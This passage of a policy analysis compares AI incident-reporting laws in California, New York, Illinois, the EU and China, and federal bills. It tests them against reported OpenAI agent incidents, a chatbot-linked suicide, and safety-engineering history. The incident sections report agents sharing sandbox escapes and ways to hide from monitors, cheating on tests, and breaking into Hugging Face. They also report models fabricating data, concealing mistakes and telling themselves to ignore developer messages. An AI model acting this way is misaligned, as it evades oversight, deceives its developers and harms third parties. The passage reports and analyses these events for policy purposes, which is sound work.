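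Legislators added the injury condition in the bill's last amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A California Legislature analysis lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill, along with new exemptions and lighter requirements for smaller developers.

The condition became controversial after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August it was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

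SB 53 also gives the state another way to learn about events that hurt nobody. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must send the summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. A summary could mention a sandbox escape, but the developer decides what the assessment covers and does not have to describe particular events.

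### The intake at the Office of Emergency Services

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters, receives the reports. Its cybersecurity centre provides a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially, according to the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The reporting section of the law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer can easily provide this information, but anyone else would find it difficult to give the reasons, because they must show that the event meets one of the four definitions. A relative of someone harmed by a chatbot could describe the conversations but would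 probably not know whether the developer had lost control of the model.

In California, developers and the public submit reports through a shared form and intake process. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so it can lawfully leave every public report unread.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which collects these reports, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so the office may learn of the most urgent incidents later than other authorities do. Reporting incidents involving models below the computing threshold is voluntary.

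Outsiders will see little of what is reported. CalMatters (2025) notes that people cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests, and that officials may redact them even when sharing them with legislators and the governor. The office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. Anonymising the summary will be hard because so few companies train frontier models. If it covered only two incidents, explaining how a safeguard failed could identify the developer, but omitting that explanation would leave other developers with little they could use.

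CalMatters also points out that SB 53 doesn't apply to systems that governments use to score people in ways that can lead to denial of services. A Californian in Marie Noon's position would need another route.

### New York and Illinois

New York originally had a broader trigger. A 2025 version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a *safety incident* as one of four events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". They were:

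- autonomous behaviour by a frontier model that no user had requested
- theft, escape, accidental release or unauthorised access involving its weights
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model

An event had to be reported if it showed that a harm of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage had become more likely, even if nobody had been injured. This is close to the definition of a catastrophic precursor. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version the legislature passed still required these events to be reported and added known cases of critical harm.

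Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment was signed in March 2026 and aligns New York's law with California's. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four triggers as SB 53, including the injury condition.

The legislature did keep its faster deadline. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) instead gives developers 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred or from facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. New York will receive reports sooner, but about the same narrow set of events. Its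 regulators may be able to adjust how the law works in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that they have direct rulemaking powers, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Dunne (2026), who describes the three state laws as apparently coordinated. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text that May, repeats the four triggers and New York's "reasonable belief" standard, but requires reports to go to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General.

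Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in January 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the May amendment, auditors check whether a company follows its published safety framework, which must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The duty to report those incidents is in a separate section that the audit doesn't have to cover. An auditor might still discover that a company had failed to investigate an event, a failure that no report form would reveal.

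All three laws let a developer comply through an equivalent federal scheme if the state approves it. In California and Illinois, such a scheme need not send incident reports to the state, while New York requires copies at the same time as the federal filing. If Congress created a national channel, California and Illinois could therefore stop receiving reports that New York would still get. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as evidence of a growing consensus on regulating frontier models, so the shared definition may spread further.

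### California's separate duties for companion chatbots

Some of the best-known individual harms from AI involve people who confided in a chatbot while suicidal. California addresses these harms in SB 243, which covers *companion chatbots*, systems designed to meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship. Since January 2026, operators of these chatbots have had to maintain a protocol to prevent them from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

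These reports contain the number of crisis referrals and a description of the operator's protocols, without details that identify users. They are useful for comparing operators but don't describe individual cases. The count can also mislead, because a chatbot that fails to recognise that a user is suicidal makes no referral. An operator whose system misses most people at risk may therefore report fewer referrals than one whose system works well.

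The office must publish data from the reports, and people injured by a violation can sue. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public view and gives injured people no comparable way to seek compensation. Reports under the two laws use different forms and go to different offices, so if one model caused harm as a companion and also deceived its developer, nobody at either office would automatically learn of both.

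### The federal bills of 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with a text dated 22 July. The bill uses California's four reporting triggers, but it would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is injured. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. Like the state laws, the bill would let members of the public file reports but would guarantee a review only for those from developers.

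Removing the condition makes the triggers much broader. An employee who opened a weights file without permission would create a reportable incident even if the weights never left the company. The bill does not define "loss of control", so companies would have to decide whether it means an agent that ignored one instruction or a model that they could not shut down. They would have a strong reason to report doubtful cases, because each day of a continuing violation could cost up to $1 million.

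The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced with a text dated 23 June, departs further from the states. It would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about several kinds of event or discovery:

- behaviour in which a model attempts to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
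- theft of weights, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's attempt to transfer its own weights
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up or automate AI research, where this could have serious implications for security
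- near misses in which only luck prevented one of these events or harms from posing a serious risk

The capability clauses cover hazards, which the other US definitions don't. A company that found during testing that its model could help an amateur make a weapon would have to report it, even if nobody had tried to make one.

The near-miss clause applies when something was reasonably likely to happen and failed to happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The bill's examples include a user who lacked the skill or the intention to do harm. A safeguard that worked as planned provides some evidence that it will work again, whereas the next user may be more competent. But the clause would exclude some safeguard failures that deserve attention, such as when an agent defeats four safeguards and the fifth stops it. The clause on evading safeguards would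 probably cover that case, but safeguards can also fail when no model is trying to get past them.

The following table compares how the US texts treat the same events.

| Event | State laws | RAISE, 2025 version | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals model weights | After death or bodily injury | If it shows increased risk | Always | Always |
| Developer loses control of a model | After death or bodily injury | If it fits a listed event and shows increased risk | Always | An attempt by the model is enough |
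| Model deceives its developer | With materially increased catastrophic risk, outside designed tests | If it fits a listed event and shows increased risk | Same as the states | Yes, with a narrower exemption for tests |
| Tests reveal a dangerous capability | No | No | No | Yes, if the risk is serious |
| Luck averts a disaster | No | If it fits a listed event and shows increased risk | If it fits another trigger | Yes |

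Both federal texts are bills as introduced, without a bill number, and neither creates a duty unless Congress enacts it.

### China

Observers can reasonably disagree about whether China requires companies to report AI incidents, because its rules cover some of these events without defining an AI incident. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and inform the authorities. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report significant incidents within hours, whatever technology was involved, so they could cover an AI agent that disrupted a network. If every duty that an AI event could trigger is counted, China has some of the fastest reporting in the world. But neither set of rules has a specific category for a model that deceives its developer or escapes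 from a test.

### The drafting choices behind the differences

A law can require a report when an AI system causes harm or when it behaves in a certain way. Harm is easier for outsiders to check, because hospitals, courts and families also know about injuries. A trigger based on behaviour can work earlier, but the evidence is mainly in the developer's logs, so officials will find it harder to prove that a company failed to report. The EU's list of harms suits individual cases well. California instead uses harm as an extra condition on events that matter mainly because of what they suggest about future harm.

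Each condition added to a definition narrows what must be reported. To report under California's deception trigger, a developer must conclude that the model used deceptive techniques, that it used them against the developer, that it did so to subvert controls or monitoring, that no evaluation was designed to elicit this, and that the manner demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. If an engineer were 80% sure of each of these five points, and the points were independent, she would be only about 33% sure of all five and might decide that no report was due. In practice the points are related, so the real figure would probably be higher, but the combined test is still much harder to meet than any of its parts.

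The requirement that the model deceive its developer also excludes some worrying behaviour. It does not cover a model that escapes its sandbox without deceiving anyone. Nor does it cover a model that lies to another company to obtain a password, unless the lie also helps the model get past its own developer's monitoring.

Developers deliberately provoke misbehaviour to study it, sometimes thousands of times in a single evaluation. Without an exemption, the most careful testers would file the most reports. SB 53 exempts deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a model that disabled its monitor during an ordinary coding test would not be exempt. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a narrower exemption for misbehaviour. It applies only if the test is the sole cause of the behaviour, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would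 act similarly once deployed. The last condition is sensible in principle, but companies often run these tests because they don't know how the model will act once deployed.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act determine which developers must report by the amount of computing power used in training, which a company can calculate. But as training methods improve, developers can produce an equally capable model with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider such advances when they review the threshold, but only allows them to raise it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Secretary of Commerce designate developers using capability or other thresholds. A capability threshold could cover the developer of a dangerous model trained with little computing power, but only if someone had tested the model well enough to detect the danger.

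### The case for narrow triggers

Reporting an incident takes time from the engineers trying to contain it, because they are usually the ones who can explain it, and a 72-hour deadline falls in the middle of that work. A company may also have to report to several jurisdictions at once. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, described how New York's original bill differed from California's in both the size of harm covered and the deadline. Shared definitions reduce this burden, but New York probably could not have adopted California's without giving up its broader trigger for reporting.

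Clear conditions also make penalties fairer. A developer can usually establish that somebody died, but two competent experts could disagree about whether an unrequested action was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If companies can't tell what they must report, some will report every minor anomaly and others will ask their lawyers to find reasons not to report.

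Confidentiality is another reason to require fewer reports. A good report on a sandbox escape explains how the model got out, which is useful to anyone trying to repeat it, and a small government office would have fewer secrets to protect if it received fewer reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act instead combines broad reporting triggers with strong legal protection. Litigants could not use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. Exceptions would allow officials to respond to a danger, enforce the reporting duty itself and pursue the company with evidence obtained elsewhere. These protections should encourage candour, but a regulator that learned the details of a fault from a report could not base a rule for that company on them.

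### The knowledge a trigger demands

The main objection to narrow triggers is that a company must often finish an investigation before it can tell whether the law required it to report. It may have to establish whether a loss of control caused an injury, or whether a model's deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. An agency with reports from several developers could judge the increase in risk better than one developer can, because it could see whether the same behaviour was appearing elsewhere. Under SB 53, however, the agency receives the report only after the developer has made that judgement alone, and the developer has a commercial interest in finding no material increase.

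This conflicts with SB 53's stated purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still uncertain what to do, and says California will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. An injury condition delays this evidence until somebody has been hurt. It also means that if the first yearly summary lists no critical safety incidents, legislators won't know whether nothing happened or whether several models escaped without injuring anyone.

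A "reasonable belief" standard solves part of the problem. Developers in New York will not be able to wait for certainty before reporting, and under Article 73 a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough. But the developer must still reasonably believe that every part of the definition is met. A developer that is confident that its model escaped and that nobody was injured has nothing to report under the loss-of-control trigger.

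Staged reporting helps when details are missing. The three state laws allow amended reports, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require an initial report followed by supplements as the company learns more. This only works if the first stage depends on facts available at the time. An engineer can see from the day's logs that an agent connected to a network outside its permitted environment, or that someone copied a weights file. Investigators can then assess whether either event made a catastrophe more likely.

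## Three events tested against the definitions

The legal definitions are easier to judge against real events. In two recent cases, OpenAI's agents misbehaved during training or testing, first on a German wiki and then inside Hugging Face's systems. In a third, a teenager died by suicide, and a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT guided him to it. Some of the tests below are hypothetical, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027 and California passed SB 53 after the teenager's death.

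### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents began posting on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, on 24 May 2026. Until then, the wiki had received about 20 edits in a decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents made roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, and about 1,000 more on other sites. Their tasks involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers with one another. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also exchanged ways to escape their sandboxes and hide their behaviour from human monitors.

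A moderator of the wiki noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents responded by creating backups. Visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site on 21 June. According to SiliconANGLE, the editing stopped the next day, but Nolan describes the episode as lasting about two months, which would take it into July. The public learned of it on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the deleted pages. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, says he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

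Three of the four triggers in the state laws clearly don't apply, because nobody stole model weights, no mass harm occurred and no loss of control injured anyone. The fourth, deception, fits better. The agents shared ways to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and because their tasks were web searches, nobody had designed the exercise to elicit deception. But the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Cheating at web searches by writing on a site anyone can edit does not make an attack with 50 casualties much more likely. One could argue that secret coordination between thousands of agents does demonstrate such a risk, but OpenAI could easily have decided otherwise.

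The wiki incident also fits European rules poorly. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* compares the incident with the Code's categories. It is hard to call the incident a serious cybersecurity breach because the agents didn't break into the wiki, and the damage to a dormant site was hardly serious harm to property.

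Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the episode anyway. Nolan wrote on 7 September that the European Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that the company had not reported it. Euractiv's article is more recent and is specifically about what OpenAI filed in Brussels, but the conflict remains unresolved.

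OpenAI said it had stayed silent because it had historically treated *misalignment*, meaning model behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question. It published such findings in research papers and in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Security incidents went to a response team set up for urgent events. The wiki did not go to that team because OpenAI had classified it as research.

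### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a difficult test of hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. METR likewise concluded in its August investigation that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

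According to California's later complaint, about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or applications.

Different people knew different parts of the story before OpenAI put them together:

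- **Late May:** An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service. The leaders in charge were not aware of the message board.
- **8 July:** With testing under way again, agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access.
- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
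- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already told the police, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.
- **19 to 21 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day.

METR's investigation can't fill in much of the earlier history. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the investigation's terms and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. The investigation also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

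#### Under state law

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the state definitions to the intrusion within days of its disclosure. They ruled out the three triggers that require harm, then examined the deception trigger part by part.

The first criterion is whether the models deceived their developer. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which could count as deception. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and the facts public in July did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

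The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. The company was testing hacking in a controlled environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company.

Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. The attack caused limited financial damage and hurt nobody, so it was far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the laws describe. Better hacking ability increases catastrophic risk, but so do most improvements in AI models. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report.

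Pho reports that California officials also said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met that threshold.

OpenAI's August account makes the third element somewhat easier to argue. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. After publishing this, OpenAI will find it awkward to maintain that the incident showed no material increase in risk. It could still reply that "catastrophic" has a specific meaning in the statute and that the agents' actions were nowhere near it. It is unclear whether the element is met, which makes it easy for a developer to decide that it has no duty to report.

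Even a mandatory report might not have added much, since the laws require little more than a date, a reason and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list the questions outsiders still had in July, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. An honest answer to the last question would have revealed the wiki six weeks before the Nightingale Collective did.

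New York's original bill might have produced a different result. Alex Bores, who sponsored it, said on X that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of the attack. That seems right, because the bill covered failures of technical controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. But disclosure would still have depended on OpenAI accepting that the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

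#### Under EU law

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the intrusion in Europe, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta are less sure that the intrusion had to be reported. The attack didn't kill or injure anyone, and it is doubtful that Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure. The access to customers' data might have breached fundamental rights, which in the EU include data protection, but the amount of data was limited. The clean-up presumably cost money, though perhaps not enough to count as serious harm to property.

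Sources beyond the Act's definition strengthen the case for a duty to report. The Commission's guidance, which isn't binding, counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, explicitly covers serious breaches. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July. Counted from that date, the Code's five-day deadline ended on 25 July.

OpenAI notified the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

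Bastians and Herbosch's worry about future incidents is especially relevant to precursors. The Hugging Face attack is comparatively easy to classify as a breach because the agents broke into another company's servers and took data. Another agent may exceed its limits just as badly but find nothing worth taking. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, which held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). If the portal had been European, a company could have argued that the breach was not serious.

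Another borderline case involves RubyGems, a public software registry. Outside researchers say OpenAI's agents looked for exploitable weaknesses there in May. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest of the researchers' claims. Euractiv reports that OpenAI discussed the matter with the AI Office but filed no formal incident report.

### The death of Adam Raine

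According to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that ChatGPT guided the teenager to suicide. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board on 5 September 2025 about reports of how its products interacted with users, particularly children. Later that month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, discussed the case with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

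A comparable death in the EU today would meet the first item in the AI Act's definition, which covers deaths that an AI system causes indirectly. Article 73 would probably not apply, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. But Article 55 and the Code of Practice would give the provider of the underlying model 10 days to report.

It is hard to say when those 10 days start, because the family will usually know the chatbot was involved before the company does. The company may first hear of it from the family's lawyer, when it has a strong incentive to dispute that its model caused the death.

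California's SB 53 would not require a report. One death is far below the threshold for mass harm, and a chatbot that responds harmfully to its user has not deceived its developer. Legislators are unlikely to have meant "loss of control" to include a model that encourages self-harm despite its training, because almost any harmful answer would then count. A lawyer could still argue that such a model is out of control.

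SB 243 addresses suicide directly, but only for companion chatbots. ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people use as a companion, so it is open to dispute whether a law about meeting users' social needs covers it. Even if it does, the yearly count of crisis referrals that the law requires would not reveal the death.

Bonta said OpenAI needed to analyse how the death happened and "make sure it doesn't happen again", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A good reporting scheme would produce the same result. Bonta had unusual leverage that a family cannot normally count on, because his office and Delaware's were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plans.

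### What each text would require

The table applies each definition to the three events as if it had been in force and had covered the company and country involved.

| Text | German wiki | Hugging Face intrusion | Chatbot death |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | Not reportable | Unclear | Not reportable |
| SB 243 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable as a death; referrals count if ChatGPT is a companion chatbot |
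| EU Article 55 with the Code of Practice | Unclear | Reportable | Reportable if the model's involvement is reasonably likely |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Unclear | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unclear: depends on "loss of control" | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |

No text clearly covers all three events. Only the EU rules would send reports of both the intrusion and the death to the same office, and their coverage is weakest for the event that did the least harm. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover both agent cases because it concerns the model's behaviour, but the death falls outside its scope.

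### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the intrusion on 16 November 2026. The suit relies on laws other than SB 53, so it is not a first test of that law's reporting duty. Xinhua and Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describe claims that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. Neither account mentions a failure to file a critical safety incident report, which is consistent with the officials' view that the attack fell below the threshold.

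According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in tests over 80 times but told the public about only 27. Bonta uses this gap as evidence of deception, arguing that the company made promises about safety while withholding facts that cast doubt on them. If the argument succeeds, developers will have a reason to disclose more or promise less. But it would not give regulators a steady supply of reports, because a consumer protection suit depends on someone already suspecting a problem.

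OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new reporting framework.

### Whether the wiki was a usable warning

The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The wiki is a good test of that claim because, according to SiliconANGLE, the editing stopped 19 days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

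Anyone who read the wiki on 22 June could have learned that OpenAI's agents would coordinate through a website nobody had given them for that purpose, help one another cheat, and share ways out of their sandboxes. The agents also created backup pages after the moderator deleted pages, which showed that they would persist when people tried to stop them. In July, agents again used an improvised message board to cheat on a test, and they rebuilt it after OpenAI's repairs wiped the first one.

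The wiki did not show that agents would attack a company. Posting on an open site requires no stolen passwords, and nothing in the published accounts of the wiki pointed to Hugging Face. The relevant warning is also easy to pick out afterwards. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". Some of the 80 incidents in the complaint may have happened after July, but an analyst in June would still have had several strange events to choose from and no way to know which mattered most.

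The wiki is much more informative when read alongside what the internal team saw in late May. Agents left their first note on OpenAI's internal service on 12 May and their first post on the wiki 12 days later. Improvised message boards in two unrelated places suggest a general habit rather than a quirk of one system, and OpenAI now believes this behaviour began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Leaders who had both accounts on 5 July would have had good reason to keep the hacking tests paused after the repairs. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than California's: OpenAI could have foreseen another coordinated escape, but its target and scale would have been harder to foresee.

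The wiki's moderator saw the posts first and could have passed the warning on through California's public portal, but officials there don't have to read what the public sends. The moderator could also have submitted the case to the AI Incident Database, but its editors have no power to stop a test.

A duty on OpenAI to report would have worked only with a short deadline. Counting from 21 June, when visitors from its network first browsed the wiki, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 24 June and a 15-day deadline on 6 July. The longer deadline would have left a government office five days to understand a brief description, ask questions and persuade the company to pause its tests. The most practical route for a report was inside OpenAI, from the researchers who study misalignment to the security team. External reporting could have helped indirectly, because a company that must report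 such events within days needs a way for its teams to tell one another about them.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, less than two weeks after the wiki became public. The framework covers tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. Its first reports concern "unexpected or concerning model behavior", and an incident can be reported even if no one was harmed. OpenAI says that under the framework it favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

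Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

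OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. It may also delay releasing details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a vulnerability. Employees who think an incident should be made public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

The first six reports cover these events:

- An unreleased model added instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
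- Models concealed mistakes and invented missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and then fabricated earnings figures that it could not find.
- Models twice uploaded data or an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training exercises exchanged requests and answers through an internal OpenAI service.
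- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites despite instructions to use only local files.

The state laws miss events of this kind. None of the six descriptions includes an injury, so only the deception trigger could apply, and most of the events would probably fail its test for catastrophic risk. But other developers can use these reports to check whether their own models do the same things, and the report on agents exchanging answers describes behaviour that preceded the Hugging Face attack. The deadlines are also short, since six business days is about half of the 15 calendar days that SB 53 allows. The company can also give early notice of an event before deciding what it means.

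The six reports also show how late disclosure can be. OpenAI describes them as behaviour it observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. A deadline that starts when staff flag a case doesn't limit how long the case can go unnoticed.

The main objection is that OpenAI decides what qualifies, which track a case belongs on and when to delay. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that expanding the current laws would be more durable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those in training and internal use. The right to escalate is also weaker than it sounds, because senior leadership would have the final say on a disagreement under the framework. Unnamed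 employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied any pressure.

The third track's lack of a fixed deadline is a particular weakness, because cases that involve outsiders are the ones where somebody else may need to act. The wiki case would probably have gone on this track. The Australian breach shows why delay matters. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

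## Whether small harms warn of disasters

The German wiki gave some warning of the attack on Hugging Face because both came from agents' habit of improvising coordination with each other. Reports of individual harms can help analysts find catastrophic precursors in a similar way, but only if everyday failures and disasters have causes in common. If they do, a shared reporting channel gives analysts many small examples of a problem before the large one happens; otherwise, the small reports mostly take up analysts' time. Safety engineers have argued since the 1930s about whether minor and major accidents share causes, using evidence mainly from factories, refineries and nuclear plants.

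### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known theory of how small accidents relate to large ones. According to the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), he analysed an insurer's incident data and concluded that for every serious injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 events that injured nobody. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle, with the serious injury at the top. Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts by people and 10% on unsafe machines.

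The theory appealed to managers because serious accidents are too rare to study at a single workplace, while harmless slips happen every week. If both arise from the same conditions, a manager can prevent serious accidents by reducing the slips.

Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety specialist Fred Manuele objected in 2002 that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why, and that Heinrich's original files no longer exist. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) adds that it is unclear whether the data came from a single business or an entire industry.

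The exact ratio matters less than what people have inferred from it. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which uses data from more than 25,000 workplaces, separates the claim that minor events outnumber serious ones in a roughly triangular pattern from the claim that minor and serious events have similar causes. The pattern can exist even if the causes are completely different.

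Suppose a chemical plant has 30 minor injuries a year, nearly all from slips and heavy lifting, and a 1% yearly chance of an explosion that would kill ten people. If better boots and handrails cut the injuries to 15, the plant's safety record looks twice as good, but the yearly chance of an explosion is still 1%.

A single ratio also can't apply to every hazard. A fall from a roof is far more likely to kill than a slip on a wet floor, so a roofing firm and an office will have different ratios, and the ratio at a company that does both kinds of work will depend on the mix. Small events are more informative about large ones when both involve the same type of hazard. A small gas leak and a large one may both come from a worn seal, so a rise in small leaks is a good reason to inspect the seals.

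### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without draining any. An instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a backup alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into a disposal system from the 1950s that had no flare to burn it off, and shot out of a stack. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited.

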